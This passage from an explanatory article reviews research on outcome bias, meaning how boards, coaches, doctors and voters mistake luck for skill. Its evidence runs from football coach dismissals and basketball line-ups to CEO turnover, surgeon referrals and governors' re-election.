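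The bonus for success also helped only the less able agents. Katok and Siemsen suggest that people who believe strongly in their own ability may care more about recognition than about a small bonus. A simpler explanation, based on their payment figures, is that the bonus gave able agents less reason to switch to the easy option. It was worth as much to an agent as ten percentage points of reputation. For less able agents, this switched the better-paid choice from the difficult option to the easy one in five of the 12 pairs. For able agents, it did so in only two, and the difficult option still paid more in five others. A larger bonus might have changed their behaviour too.

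The participants were students who made choices on a computer and did no actual work. They knew their own ability and the exact odds, which an engineer choosing a design would not know. Katok and Siemsen therefore treat the success rates as evidence that the problem can occur, but do not claim that it would be the same size in a real research department.

### Working harder when ability is hidden

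Concern for reputation can also make people work harder. Koch, Morgenstern and Raab (2009), in *Career concerns incentives*, tested Holmstrom's model with 84 students in Bonn and London. In each round, managers had a random ability between 0 and 19, which nobody knew. They chose an effort between 0 and 19, with each extra unit costing more than the last. Their output was the sum of ability and effort, so it was a graded result rather than a success or failure.

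Employers then competed to hire the managers. An employer earned the manager's ability minus the wage, so employers gained nothing from effort. In one version, employers saw only the output. In the other, they also saw the manager's ability, so effort could not affect their opinion of it.

Managers chose an average effort of 6.96 when their ability was hidden and 4.17 when employers could see it. They made no effort at all in 17 per cent of rounds when ability was hidden and in 40 per cent when it was visible. The difference supports Holmstrom's theory, but the 4.17 is puzzling because effort gained managers nothing when their ability was visible. Koch and colleagues attribute it mainly to mistakes. A manager who wasted effort usually still made a profit in that round, so she had little sign that she was doing something wrong. Only the difference of about 2.8 units, rather than the whole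 6.96, is therefore good evidence of the effect of career concerns.

Hiding ability gave managers a reason to work because effort then raised their wage offers. When employers saw only output, an extra unit of effort raised offers by about 0.43, and an extra unit of ability raised them by 0.38. The difference was not statistically significant, as one would expect if employers could not tell effort from ability. When employers could see ability, effort had almost no effect on their offers.

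In the theory, effort can be as high as 12 when ability is hidden, because an extra unit of output can raise the wage by a full unit. In the experiment, it raised the wage by less than half a unit. Given employers' actual offers, a manager would have earned most with an effort of 5, so the average manager worked slightly too hard.

Employers were fairly good at seeing through this effort. After the eighth round, Koch and colleagues asked them what ability they would expect at each level of output, and the average answers were close to the truth. But managers accepted the highest offer, which often came from the employer who had overestimated them most. In the first six rounds, 77 per cent of accepted offers lost money for the employer. This fell to 36 per cent in the last six, as employers learned to bid less. Employers can therefore judge ability accurately on average and still overpay the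 people they hire.

In an earlier experiment by Irlenbusch and Sliwka (2006), managers instead worked harder when employers could see effort and ability separately. Employers profited from effort, so managers could work hard to show that they were willing to do so again. Koch and colleagues removed this motive by making effort worthless to employers. Hiding ability is therefore more likely to increase effort when employers care mainly about talent, but letting them see effort can increase it more when they also value a willingness to work.

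## Evidence from professional sport

Professional coaches, unlike the participants in these experiments, can lose their jobs after a run of bad results. A football club's board also gets a new result most weeks, while company results arrive only quarterly or yearly, and nobody can manipulate the score. Jedelhauser, Flepp and colleagues (2024) give these reasons for studying football coaches in *Outcome Bias Under Pressure*.

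Football (soccer) also has few goals, so luck matters a lot. *Skills vs. luck* (2025), a study of European men's leagues, attributes about 40 per cent of the variation in how far teams finish above or below expectations to skill and 60 per cent to luck. Over 38 matches, the standard deviations are about 6 points for skill and 7 for luck. If skill stays constant, they are about 3 and 5 points halfway through the season, so skill accounts for only about 27 per cent of the variation. If a team is four points below expectations at that stage, its board should attribute only about one point to skill, which includes the players' skill as well as the coach's.

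### When the result is nearly a coin toss

A centimetre or two can decide whether a shot that hits the post bounces in or out. Gauriot and Page (2019), in *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, compared shots that went in off the post with shots from similar positions that hit it and stayed out. According to their article for The Conversation, *Skill vs luck*, they collected more than 13,000 shots that hit a post in matches played in England, France, Germany, Italy and Spain between 2006 and 2016.

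Players whose shots went in off the post had performed no better on average than players whose shots hit the post and stayed out. But coaches gave the scorers more playing time in the next match, and journalists and fans rated them higher. The University of Technology Sydney (2019) reports that a lucky goal helped most when it was critical to the result and the player was not yet established. A coach can reasonably learn more from one result when a player has a short record, but should learn almost nothing about any player from a bounce off the post.

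Gauriot and Page describe their finding as a reward for luck, but they compare lucky players with unlucky ones, so it could equally be a punishment for missing.

Jedelhauser and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by Kausel, Ventura and Rodríguez of matches that went to penalty shoot-outs. Outside raters gave better marks to players whose team won the shoot-out, although the teams had been level until then. Taking penalties requires some skill, so the result of a shoot-out is less random than that of a shot off the post. But the result is hardly any evidence of how well a defender played beforehand.

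In basketball, a one-point defeat is almost as good a performance as a one-point win. Suppose a coach thinks it equally likely that his line-up is good or bad. A good line-up wins by two points on average and a bad one loses by two, with a standard deviation of 12 points in both cases. Bayes' rule then gives these probabilities that the line-up is good:

| Result | Coach uses the score | Coach uses only "won" or "lost" |
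|---|---|---|
| Win by 20 | 64% | 57% |
| Win by 1 | 51% | 57% |
| Loss by 1 | 49% | 43% |
| Loss by 20 | 36% | 43% |

A coach who uses the score should react almost identically to a narrow win and a narrow loss. But Lefgren, Platt and Price found in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (2015) that professional basketball coaches change their strategy more often after a loss than after a win, even when the loss was narrow or expected. In *The Blame Game*, an article for Behavioral Scientist, Price puts the difference at 17 per cent for changes to the starting line-up, using more than 20,000 games in the National Basketball Association (NBA).

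The researchers also looked at opponents' free throws, which are undefended. *Sometimes you win, sometimes you lose* (Dawn, 2014) reports that a coach is half a percentage point more likely to change his line-up for the next game if opponents score 80 per cent of their free throws instead of 70. The effect is small, but it is hard to explain as sensible learning, because the coach can't affect how well the other team takes free throws.

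*Moral victories might spare you losing again* (BYU News) reports that, in the economists' model, hasty changes cause a team to lose about one extra game a season. Coaches also changed too little after narrow wins, especially in games their team should have won easily. This is the other half of the mistake in the table.

In an earlier version, Lefgren, Platt and Price (2011) found the same pattern among American football coaches. Meier, Flepp and Franck (2023), in *Replication: Do Coaches Stick With What Barely Worked?*, confirmed it in women's professional basketball, college basketball and the National Football League.

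Coaches also misjudge individual players in this way. *When and Why Do Supervisors' Evaluations Overweight Subordinates' Performance Outcomes?* (Ferguson, 2025) compared coaches' ratings of professional football players after narrow wins and narrow losses. A narrow loss sharply lowered the ratings and tripled player turnover. The bias was smaller when coaches had more complete objective measures.

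### Opponents' injuries and coaches' jobs

Jedelhauser and colleagues wanted a kind of luck that they could measure over a whole season, so they counted the key players missing from each team's opponents. A key player was one who started more than 90 per cent of the matches he could have played. A coach may be partly to blame for injuries to his own players, for example if he trains them too hard, but he is hardly responsible for injuries to his opponents' players.

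One study measured a team's luck as the number of absences among its opponents so far that season minus the league median at the same stage. After 20 matches of the 2018/19 season, Arsenal had benefited from five absences against a median of 6.5, so its luck was −1.5. Eight matches later, it had benefited from 11 against a median of nine, so its luck was 2.

The data cover the top leagues of England, France, Germany, Italy and Spain from 2016/17 to 2020/21. After leaving out matches that followed a club's first dismissal of the season, the sample had 14,458 team-match observations according to the paper's text, and 15,458 according to its tables. Clubs dismissed 149 coaches, or about one per hundred observations. The main estimates are:

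| One standard deviation more of | Chance of dismissal per match | Compared with the average of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Luck overall | 0.28 points lower | 28% lower |
| Bad luck | 0.36 points higher | 36% higher |
| Good luck | Almost unchanged | No detectable effect |

The paper gives the figure for bad luck as 52 per cent, but this seems to be a mistake, because multiplying its coefficient of 0.00437 by its standard deviation of 0.826 gives 0.36 percentage points.

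These estimates hold constant the share of matches that the team has won. They therefore exclude what is presumably the main way bad luck endangers a coach, which is by costing his team wins. A club might have won 40 per cent of its matches by October and the same share by January, after facing stronger opponents than usual in between. The January record is more impressive, so a board that allowed for luck would be less likely to dismiss the coach then. A board that only counted wins would treat the two records alike. The estimates suggest that boards instead become more likely to dismiss him.

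The most likely reason is that the share of wins counts a draw as a defeat and ignores both the margin and the order of the matches. An unlucky team may have lost games that it would otherwise have drawn, or lost them more recently. The 28 per cent is therefore not the whole effect of luck on dismissal. Leaving out the controls gives 22 per cent, but that estimate also compares different clubs, so the gap between the two figures doesn't show how much of the effect comes from luck changing the share of wins.

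The effect is also surprisingly large. A team gains about 0.09 points for each key opponent who is missing, so one standard deviation of luck, about 1.6 absences, adds only 0.14 points in total. *For What It's Worth* (Van Ours, 2025) estimates that, in the same leagues, each point a team gains above expectations lowers the rate at which clubs replace coaches by 28 to 39 per cent. On that basis, 0.14 points should lower it by 5 to 7 per cent. The injury study's margin of error includes an effect that small, as well as one near 50 per cent. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that luck affects dismissals, but poor evidence of the size of the effect.

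The difference between the effects of good and bad luck on dismissal is borderline in the main analysis but clearer in a second one, which follows each coach's time at a club. In that analysis, each extra unit of bad luck raises the dismissal rate by about 37 per cent. The estimated effect of good luck is almost exactly zero, although the data are also consistent with a reduction of up to about 16 per cent per unit. Jedelhauser and colleagues add that dismissals may not be a good measure of whether boards give coaches credit, because a board can reward a coach in ways other than keeping him.

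They also find that boards react more strongly to bad luck when they are under pressure. If a team is level with its final position of the previous season, each unit of bad luck raises the chance of dismissal by 0.5 percentage points per match. If the team is five places lower, each unit raises it by 1.3 points. The researchers suggest that pressure distracts boards and makes them rely on results.

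However, boards under pressure dismiss more coaches anyway, so the same proportional effect would be larger in percentage points. The second analysis, which measures proportional effects, provides weak evidence that falling below last season's position strengthens the reaction. It provides stronger evidence that the reaction is greater for teams in the relegation places, which may drop to a lower division.

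These figures come from the February 2024 version of the study. Jedelhauser, Flepp and colleagues (2024) drew the same conclusions in their May revision, *Does Performance Pressure Accentuate Outcome Bias?*, and the *Journal of Economic Behavior & Organization* published the study under the new title in 2025.

### What expected goals add to the score

A football board can learn more from how well its team played than from whether it won. The most common measure of how well a team played is *expected goals*. Analysts use thousands of past shots to estimate how often a given kind of shot goes in, based on its distance and angle, the part of the body used and the type of attack. If that kind of shot goes in one time in ten, each one counts as 0.1 expected goals, whether or not it goes in. Adding up these values for a team's shots gives the number of goals an average team would have scored from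 the same chances.

Van Ours converts these totals into expected points by treating the goals of each team as independent and giving them a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counting chance events. If a team creates chances worth 1.8 goals and its opponent's are worth 0.9, it has a 59 per cent chance of winning, a 23 per cent chance of drawing and an 18 per cent chance of losing. A win is worth three points and a draw one, so its performance is worth

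3 × 0.59 + 0.23 ≈ 2.0 points.

Nearly one time in five, a team that plays this well will lose and get nothing.

To see what this could teach a board, suppose that in every match one team has chances worth 1.8 goals and the other 0.9. An able coach's team is the better side in 60 per cent of its matches and a less able coach's team in 40 per cent. The coach starts with a reputation of 50 per cent, and his team loses:

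| What the board knows | Coach's reputation |
|---|---|
| His team lost | 45% |
| His team lost but had the better chances | 60% |
| His team lost and had the worse chances | 40% |

On these numbers, a board needs about 175 matches, or more than four and a half seasons, to become 95 per cent confident in an able coach if it sees only wins, draws and losses. If it knows which side had the better chances, it needs about 36 matches, or just under one season.

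Real expected goals are less exact than this. They are calculated as if an average player took each shot, so they can underrate a team with unusually good finishers. But van Ours cites work by Brechot and Flepp showing that a team's recent expected goals predict its later results better than its recent goals do. *When good luck turns against you* explains that expected goals are less noisy because teams have many more shots than goals.

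Flepp and Franck (2021), in *The Performance Effects of Wise and Unwise Managerial Dismissals*, used expected goals to classify five seasons of dismissals in the five big leagues. They called a dismissal wise if the team had actually played badly, and unwise if it had played better than its results indicated. They then compared each group with teams that had similar records but kept their coach.

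After a wise dismissal, teams did better than similar teams that kept their coach. After an unwise one, results also improved, but no more than at unlucky clubs that kept their coach. That improvement is regression to the mean, because a run of bad results usually includes some bad luck, which doesn't last. A board that looks only at points will see results improve in both cases and think it made the right choice.

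The clubs in this comparison did not dismiss coaches at random. A board that kept its coach may have known of a strength that expected goals do not measure, such as a good relationship with the players. The finding is still the best evidence from sport that a richer record would help a board decide whom to dismiss, as well as judge the coach more fairly.

Most clubs seem to make little use of that record in the short run. Van Ours studied 264 coach replacements in the five leagues between 2017/18 and 2024/25. He measured disappointment by comparing a team's points with the number implied by bookmakers' pre-match odds, which allow for the strength of its opponents. In all five leagues, clubs were more likely to replace a coach if his team had been disappointing since the start of the season or had won few points in the last three matches. Expected points in those three matches had no clear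 effect except in Germany, where the evidence was modest.

When clubs replaced a coach whose recent results were no better than his team's play, they won between 0.24 and 0.42 more points per match afterwards. But by the end of the season they were still about as far below the bookmakers' expectations as on the day they replaced him. Van Ours concludes that the improvement was regression to the mean. This argument has a gap because bookmakers may raise their expectations when a good new coach arrives. A team he had improved would then only match expectations.

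*Dust in the Wind* (Van Ours, 2026) fills much of this gap with data from seven seasons of the top Dutch league, during which clubs replaced 31 coaches. Van Ours compared these cases with seasons in which the same clubs were about equally disappointing but kept their coach. Clubs improved by 0.21 points per match after replacing a coach, and by 0.38 after the equivalent moment in seasons when they kept him. The difference is not statistically significant. These results make a large average benefit from replacement unlikely, but with so few cases, the data would still fit a benefit of about 0.1 points per match.

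This doesn't necessarily contradict Flepp and Franck. If some dismissals help and others change nothing, the average effect may be too small to detect.

Dutch boards' decisions to dismiss coaches depended about as much on expected points since the start of the season as on actual points, but over the last three matches only actual points mattered. Van Ours suggests that boards may react emotionally to recent results and think more carefully about a whole season. Dutch boards may also be able to judge coaches more easily on how the team plays because the coach usually doesn't buy or sell the players.

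### Why a board might dismiss a coach it thinks was unlucky

A board may dismiss an unlucky coach without believing that the coach is bad, for example because the club is in danger of relegation. The usual retention rule compares how well the coach and a newcomer would do on average, but a club near the bottom mostly needs to avoid relegation.

Van Ours gives a simple model in which a coach's ability lies between 0 and 1, and the club earns nothing unless his ability is above some minimum. If the minimum is 0.6 and the club knows its coach is at 0.55, it should replace him. A new coach is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale, so he is worse on average, at 0.5, but he has a 40 per cent chance of being good enough, while the present coach has none.

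This could also explain part of the reaction to bad luck among teams in the relegation places. A team that has lost points through bad luck needs more from its remaining matches, so gambling on a new coach may become worthwhile even if the board doesn't blame the current one. It can't explain why basketball coaches change their line-up in response to the other side's good free-throw shooting.

Another reason is that supporters and journalists judge the board, and Van Ours points out that they judge mostly by the score. If a club replaces its coach and results improve, the board looks wise, and if they don't, it has at least tried something. If the club keeps him and results get worse, everyone blames the board, but if they get better, hardly anyone notices that the board was right.

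In *Inference from Extreme Failure in Organizations*, Maslach, Liu and Denrell propose a similar explanation for Formula One motor racing. They studied 6,375 results from 405 races between 1996 and 2012. They used the starting position each driver earned on Saturday as a measure of skill and compared it with the driver's result in Sunday's race. The drivers who did worst on Sunday were not the least skilled on average.

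That can happen if the very worst results come mostly from events that could hit anyone. Suppose engines fail in 10 per cent of races, whoever is driving. Otherwise, able drivers finish in the front half 70 per cent of the time and the back half 20 per cent, while less able drivers finish there 30 and 60 per cent of the time. Starting from even odds, the results lead to these reputations:

| Result | Able driver | Less able driver | Reputation afterwards |
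|---|---|---|---|
| Front half | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| Back half | 20% | 60% | 25% |
| Engine failure | 10% | 10% | 50% |

A driver who doesn't finish should have a better reputation than one who finishes slowly. Yet Maslach and colleagues found that drivers with the worst results were the most likely to lose their jobs, except in high-status teams.

The Saturday position is an imperfect measure of skill because it also depends on the car. A good driver in a fast but unreliable car would start near the front and often finish last. The Sunday result would still be a poor guide to skill, but the car's effect on the Saturday position makes it harder to say how skilled the dismissed drivers were.

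Maslach and colleagues then ran hiring experiments. Participants could learn that an extreme failure did not indicate poor skill, but they would hire people with the worst results only if the researchers had first primed them to feel powerful. The researchers conclude that people may understand the role of luck but doubt that others do. Someone who hires a driver after a terrible season has to defend the choice to people who may judge the driver only by that season.

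For example, suppose that keeping an unlucky driver is worth £1 million to a team if its sponsors excuse his failures, but costs it £3 million if they don't. The team should keep him only if it is more than 75 per cent sure that the sponsors will excuse him. The sponsors may all privately agree that he was unlucky, but the team will dismiss him if it isn't confident of that. Each sponsor may then take the dismissal as a sign that the others blamed him. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, where everyone acts on a belief that few of them hold because each thinks the others hold it.

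High-status teams may tolerate bad results more because they have less to fear from others' opinions. But they may also have better engineers who can tell them why a car failed, or drivers with records long enough that one bad season matters little. The experiments help rule out these alternatives, since participants could learn what failure meant and still avoided the people who had failed. However, priming effects have often been hard to replicate, so it is less certain that power plays a role than that people are reluctant to hire those who have failed.

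If the explanation also applies to football, giving a board better information about its coach may not stop it from sacking him. Any board can look up its team's expected goals, but it still has to answer to supporters who have looked only at the score.

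## Executives, surgeons and politicians

Company boards also answer to shareholders, who usually watch the share price. Fisman et al. (2014), in *Governance and CEO Turnover*, suggest that boards may dismiss the wrong executives when shareholders strongly influence the decision. But a board has much more information than wins and losses, because it can see how far the shares rose or fell and how rival companies did in the same year.

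### Chief executives in a downturn

Suppose a retailer's shares fall by 30 per cent in a year when other retailers' shares fall by 25 per cent. The chief executive did not cause the first 25 points of the fall, so the board should judge her on the other five. An executive whose company's shares rise by 20 per cent while its rivals' shares rise by 25 per cent has done equally badly. In a simple learning model like Hermalin and Weisbach's, the two executives should be equally likely to be dismissed.

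Jenter and Kanaan (2015), in *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, found that chief executives are much more likely to be forced out when their industry does badly. They studied 3,365 departures of chief executives from 3,042 firms between 1993 and 2009, and classified 875 as forced. A fall in an industry's performance from the 90th to the 10th percentile doubled the chance of a forced departure. A fall in the whole stock market also raised it, but by less. Industry performance had a large effect on executives who were behind their rivals but little effect on those who were ahead. Boards seemed to allow only partly for industry conditions when judging their chief executives.

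Forced departures are hard to identify because many executives resign before anyone fires them. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Performance-Induced CEO Turnover* (2020) reports estimates of the share of departures caused by poor performance, whoever made the decision: 82 per cent of those an algorithm labelled forced and 41 per cent of those it labelled voluntary. If the same rates applied to Jenter and Kanaan's sample, poor performance would explain about 720 of the forced departures and 1,020 of the voluntary ones. A study that counts only forced departures may therefore miss more than half of the executives who lose their jobs because of poor performance.

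In an early draft, which Fisman et al. quote, Jenter and Kanaan concluded that boards make systematic mistakes. In the published paper, they offer mistakes as only one of three possible explanations. Another is that an executive can affect her rivals' results. If an industry has only four large firms and she starts a price war, all four will do badly, and her board can fairly hold her responsible for some of the industry's fall. This can hardly explain why dismissals also rise when the whole stock market falls.

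The third explanation is that downturns give boards more reason to dismiss executives, either because the job has changed or because the board has learned more about the person doing it. A retailer that wanted someone good at opening shops during a boom may want someone good at closing them during a slump, and the executive it dismisses may be as able as ever. Eisfeldt and Kuhnen make this kind of argument in *CEO Turnover in a Competitive Assignment Framework* (2010), using a model in which it can be efficient for dismissals to depend on how the whole industry is doing.

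A downturn can also give a board better evidence of a chief executive's ability than a boom does. If nearly every retailer makes money in a boom, a profit is little evidence that the company is well run. Schäfer's *How much do boards learn about CEO ability in crises?* (2025) tested this idea on data covering more than 500,000 months of chief executives' careers between 1993 and 2020, according to TU Dresden's *Do boards learn about their CEOs' capabilities during crises?* (2025). Good results in a crisis protected an executive from later dismissal more than good results in a boom did. The more crises a board had already seen an executive through, the less it reacted to her latest results, as one would expect if it had already learned most of what it needed to know about her ability.

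These findings show that boards treat a crisis as informative, but they could be wrong to do so. In a crisis, executives with low measured ability were the most likely to lose their jobs, while in good times they were hardly at a disadvantage. This is more convincing evidence that boards are right, because a board that simply blamed whoever was in charge would put able executives in just as much danger. The measure of ability is only a proxy, however, so some executives with low scores may have been unlucky before.

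### Just above and just below zero

The best evidence that boards do make mistakes comes from a narrower comparison. Raphael Flepp, who also worked on the studies of football coaches, describes it in *Uninformative Performance Signals and Forced CEO Turnover* (2021), a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Flepp compared companies whose shareholders had made a very small gain over the year with companies whose shareholders had made a very small loss. Nobody can control a share price precisely enough to determine which group a company falls into.

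When a board judges an executive, it should treat an annual return of 1 per cent almost the same as one of −1 per cent. Suppose that an able executive adds five percentage points a year to the return, and that luck has a standard deviation of 30 points. If the board starts by giving her a 50 per cent chance of being able, the higher return should leave that chance only about a quarter of a percentage point above where the lower return would.

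Yet executives with a barely positive return were about 1.9 percentage points less likely to lose their jobs than those with a barely negative one, roughly half the risk. Flepp found a similar effect for companies that barely beat or barely missed the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Between 1993 and 2018, boards reacted less over time to whether the return was above zero and more to whether it was above the index. Boards apparently adopted a better benchmark but still judged executives by whether they cleared it, even narrowly.

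The sample has about 28,000 company-years and a dismissal rate of 2.9 per cent, or roughly 800 dismissals. Only dismissals close to the line count towards the comparison, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger than 1.9 points. But the idea that crises reveal ability can't explain the effect, because companies at 1 per cent and −1 per cent face much the same conditions.

In *Struck by Luck*, a later version of this work, Flepp and Meier (2024) found that the effect is weaker on boards with more experienced directors and stronger when misinformed institutional investors pressure the board. So some directors may dismiss an executive to satisfy investors, even if they know that the minus sign means nothing.

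None of this shows how much of the doubling in bad times is a mistake, because boards could learn a lot from a crisis and still react foolishly to a result just because it is negative.

### Pay for luck

Boards also reward executives for good luck. In *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001) found that executives' pay rose as much for a dollar of profit that came from events they could not control as for any other dollar. In the simplest models, a chief executive should not earn more because a higher oil price added $10 million to an oil company's profits. To separate luck from skill, researchers usually predict a company's result from something outside it, such as the price of oil or the results of its industry, then call the predicted part luck and the rest skill.

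They took this as a sign that some executives had gained control over their own pay. Executives in better-governed companies were paid less for luck. The pattern persisted in American companies in the decade from 1997 but declined in the next decade, when companies had to disclose more about pay.

There are more innocent explanations. Holmstrom worried that oil executives may invest badly if their pay ignores the oil price. *Should companies reward CEOs for being lucky?* gives another reason, for bonuses that a company can choose not to pay. An executive will work for such a bonus only if she trusts the company to keep its word, which is easier in a lucky year. So it may make sense to promise larger bonuses in good years than in bad ones, even if everybody knows that the years differ only by luck.

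### A death or a recovery

A surgeon's record is much closer to a list of successes and failures. A patient referred for an operation usually lives and occasionally dies, and the referring doctor then has to decide where to send the next patient.

*Interpreting Signals in the Labor Market* (Sarsons, 2017) used these referrals to measure what American doctors think of surgeons. The data are a 20 per cent sample of claims between 2008 and 2012 from Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. A bad result was a death within seven days of the operation. A good result was an unexpected recovery, in which a patient from the riskiest 1 per cent of cases survived and was not readmitted to hospital within 30 days. Only 26 per cent of these cases ended this way.

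Sarsons matched male and female surgeons who did the same kind of operation on similar patients, and who had similar experience and numbers of referrals. This gave 7,757 matches for deaths and 6,979 for recoveries. The table shows how many more or fewer patients the referring doctor sent the surgeon each quarter afterwards:

| Change in referrals per quarter | Male surgeon | Female surgeon |
|---|---|---|
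| After a death, compared with before it | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| After a death, compared with similar surgeons whose patient lived | −0.22 | −0.60 |
| After an unexpected recovery, compared with before it | +0.60 | +0.35 |
| After an unexpected recovery, compared with similar surgeons whose patient died or returned to hospital | +0.25 | +0.15 |

Male and female surgeons had both been receiving 0.65 referrals a quarter just before the death, so the women lost about a third. The men's referrals did not fall, but they received fewer than men whose patients lived, because referrals were still growing in these new working relationships. Sarsons estimates that a male surgeon would have to lose three patients before a doctor treated him as a female surgeon is treated after losing one.

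After a patient died under a female surgeon, the share of the referring doctor's new referrals that went to other women in her specialty also fell, by 53 per cent. A death under a male surgeon had no such effect on referrals to other men, and an unexpected recovery under a female surgeon did not clearly increase referrals to other women.

### Which prior beliefs would explain this

It is tempting to say that the doctors simply started with a lower opinion of women. Bayes' rule gives a surprising answer. Suppose that able surgeons lose 1 per cent of their patients and less able ones 3 per cent, and that very risky patients recover 35 per cent of the time with an able surgeon and 15 per cent with a less able one:

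| Surgeon's reputation beforehand | After a death | After an unexpected recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 18% (down 22 points) | 61% (up 21 points) |
| 60% | 33% (down 27 points) | 78% (up 18 points) |

Under Bayes' rule, a surgeon with a better reputation loses more from a patient's death and gains less from a recovery, because the death is more surprising and the recovery less so. In the data, women lose more from a death and gain less from a recovery than men do. A doctor who followed Bayes' rule would therefore have to have started with a higher opinion of women than of men to produce these numbers.

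Sarsons proves a more general version. For the results to fit Bayes' rule, doctors would have to believe either that women are better surgeons on average, or that the difference between the spread of women's ability and the spread of men's grows as doctors see more results. Neither belief matches the surgeons' measured ability, which has nearly the same distribution for both sexes, with a slightly higher average for women. Uncertainty alone can't explain the results either. Doctors might well have known less about women, who were only 17 per cent of the surgeons, but then a recovery under a woman should also have impressed them more than one under a man.

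Sarsons favors the view that doctors explain away results that surprise them. A doctor who holds the stereotype that women are worse surgeons would attribute the unexpected death of a woman's patient to her ability and an unexpected recovery to luck. The doctor would do the reverse for a male surgeon. Sarsons accepts that the data can't distinguish this from doctors reasoning correctly from false beliefs.

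The argument from Bayes' rule also depends on how doctors' opinions affect their referrals. The table above shows reputation, and doctors may not cut referrals in proportion to it. If doctors stop referring patients to a surgeon only when her reputation falls below some limit, a small difference in starting opinion could make a large difference to her referrals after a death. But the matched surgeons had been getting the same number of referrals, which suggests that doctors did not think very differently of them beforehand.

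For sicker patients to explain why men lost fewer referrals after a death, men's patients would have to be much sicker than women's in ways the claims do not record. Sarsons finds that a man whose patient was in the safest tenth lost about as many referrals as a woman whose patient was in the seventh tenth, so the hidden risk would have to make up for that whole gap. A death also did not predict worse results for women than for men, since female surgeons' later patients were, if anything, slightly less likely to die than those of comparable men.

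The gap in how doctors treated male and female surgeons disappeared once a surgeon had completed about 22 successful operations for the same doctor in the previous year. But women may find it hard to reach that number, because after a patient died, the doctor sent them fewer patients. Those patients were also safer, so their survival showed less about the surgeon's skill. Women's Medicare income from that doctor fell by 60 per cent after a death, compared with 30 per cent for men.

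### How many operations it takes to find a poor surgeon

One death is weak evidence that a surgeon is poor, whatever the surgeon's sex. About 0.8 per cent of patients in Sarsons's data died within a week. Suppose that one surgeon in ten is poor and loses 2 per cent of patients, while the rest lose 1 per cent. A single death then raises the probability that a surgeon is poor from 10 to 18 per cent, and more than four-fifths of deaths would be among the other surgeons' patients.

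A hospital might decide to investigate any surgeon with so many deaths that an average surgeon would have no more than a 5 per cent chance of reaching that number. With these death rates, the rule works as follows:

| Operations | Deaths expected for an average surgeon | Deaths that trigger an investigation | Average surgeons investigated | Poor surgeons investigated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 4 | 2% | 14% |
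| 300 | 3 | 7 | 3% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 16 | 5% | 85% |

A surgeon who does 100 of these operations a year would need ten years to reach the bottom row. After three years, or 300 operations, the hospital would still miss 61 per cent of surgeons whose patients die twice as often as they should. If one surgeon in ten were poor, about 43 per cent of the surgeons it did investigate at that point would be average.

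The number of deaths the hospital expects matters most. If an average surgeon lost 5 per cent of patients and a poor one 10 per cent, 200 operations would be enough to expect ten deaths, and the rule would work at least as well as in the bottom row.

Walker, Neuburger and colleagues studied heart surgery, hip fractures and two kinds of cancer operation in *Public reporting of surgeon outcomes* (2013), when England was about to publish individual surgeons' death rates. They found that many surgeons do too few operations for their death rates to reveal even a doubled risk of death. They worried most about "false complacency", where patients take a lack of evidence that a surgeon is poor as evidence that she is good. Where most surgeons do too few operations, they recommended publishing results for the team or hospital instead. This gives larger numbers, but good colleagues' results can then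 mask a poor surgeon's.

A doctor who relies on his own patients has a much smaller record than the hospital does. Sarsons found no sign that doctors outside the referring doctor's practice changed their referrals after a death, and only weak signs that doctors within small practices did. McCarthy and Richards-Shubik (*Learning and the Efficiency of Expert Referrals*, 2026) studied 4.5 million joint replacements and also found that family doctors respond to their own patients' outcomes. They estimate that if doctors were fully informed, about a quarter of patients would go to a different specialist, and patients' results would improve by a small but meaningful amount. That estimate depends on a model of how doctors learn, so it is less certain than the finding that doctors respond to their own patients' outcomes.

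### Adjusting for risk

A count of deaths is unfair to surgeons who take difficult cases. *Risk adjustment* compares a surgeon's deaths with the number that an average surgeon would have had with the same patients. In Sarsons's version, a statistical model predicts each patient's chance of dying from the operation, their age, sex and race, and an index of their other illnesses. The surgeon's score is then

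**average of (predicted chance of death − 1 if the patient died, or 0 if the patient lived)**.

Suppose two surgeons each operate on 100 people. The first has patients with a predicted risk of death of 1 per cent and loses two, so her score is (1 − 2)/100, or −0.01. The second has patients with a predicted risk of 6 per cent and loses four. Her score is higher, at (6 − 4)/100, or +0.02, even though twice as many of her patients died.

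The prediction serves the same purpose as an observer's estimate of how hard a task was, and it can be wrong in the same way. If the second surgeon's patients were healthier than their records suggest, with a true risk of 3 per cent, she did worse than an average surgeon would have done with them. Risk adjustment also doesn't remove the effect of chance when numbers are small, and a good surgeon will commonly have two deaths where the model expected one.

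A surgeon who can see more than the model can also improve her score by choosing her patients. Suppose the model puts a patient's risk of dying in surgery at 5 per cent, but the patient looks frail and the surgeon puts it at 15 per cent. If she operates, she adds an expected 0.15 deaths to her record, while the model predicts only 0.05. If she declines, her record does not change. But if the patient has a 30 per cent chance of dying without the operation, declining doubles the patient's risk. The surgeon is in the same position as the adviser who drops a good project because only a recommended project can visibly fail.

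New York and Pennsylvania began publishing risk-adjusted death rates for heart bypass surgery in the early 1990s. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly heart patients in those two states with similar patients in states that published nothing. After publication, hospitals in New York and Pennsylvania performed bypass surgery on healthier patients than before, relative to hospitals in the other states. They also did more of these operations, but the extra ones went to healthier people. Sicker heart attack patients fared worse, and treatment cost more overall.

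Publication also helped patients end up at hospitals better suited to how ill they were, but Dranove and colleagues concluded that the reports did more harm than good, at least in the short run. Their design is strong because they followed everyone who had a heart attack, including people who never had surgery. A researcher who looked only at surgeons' records would have seen death rates fall and probably called the policy a success. The study doesn't cover later years, when hospitals had more time to improve and statisticians had better models of risk.

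### Governors, oil and football

Voters know much less about a governor than a board knows about its chief executive, and they can decide only whether to re-elect. In *Are Voters Rational?* (2002), the economist Justin Wolfers studied how they respond to economic changes that no governor could have caused, such as movements in the price of oil, which is set by world markets. He found that voters in oil-producing American states tend to re-elect their governors when the price rises and remove them when it falls. In states whose economies rise and fall sharply with the national economy, governors also do well at the polls in national booms and badly in national recessions. Voters seemed to make some allowance for the national economy, but too little.

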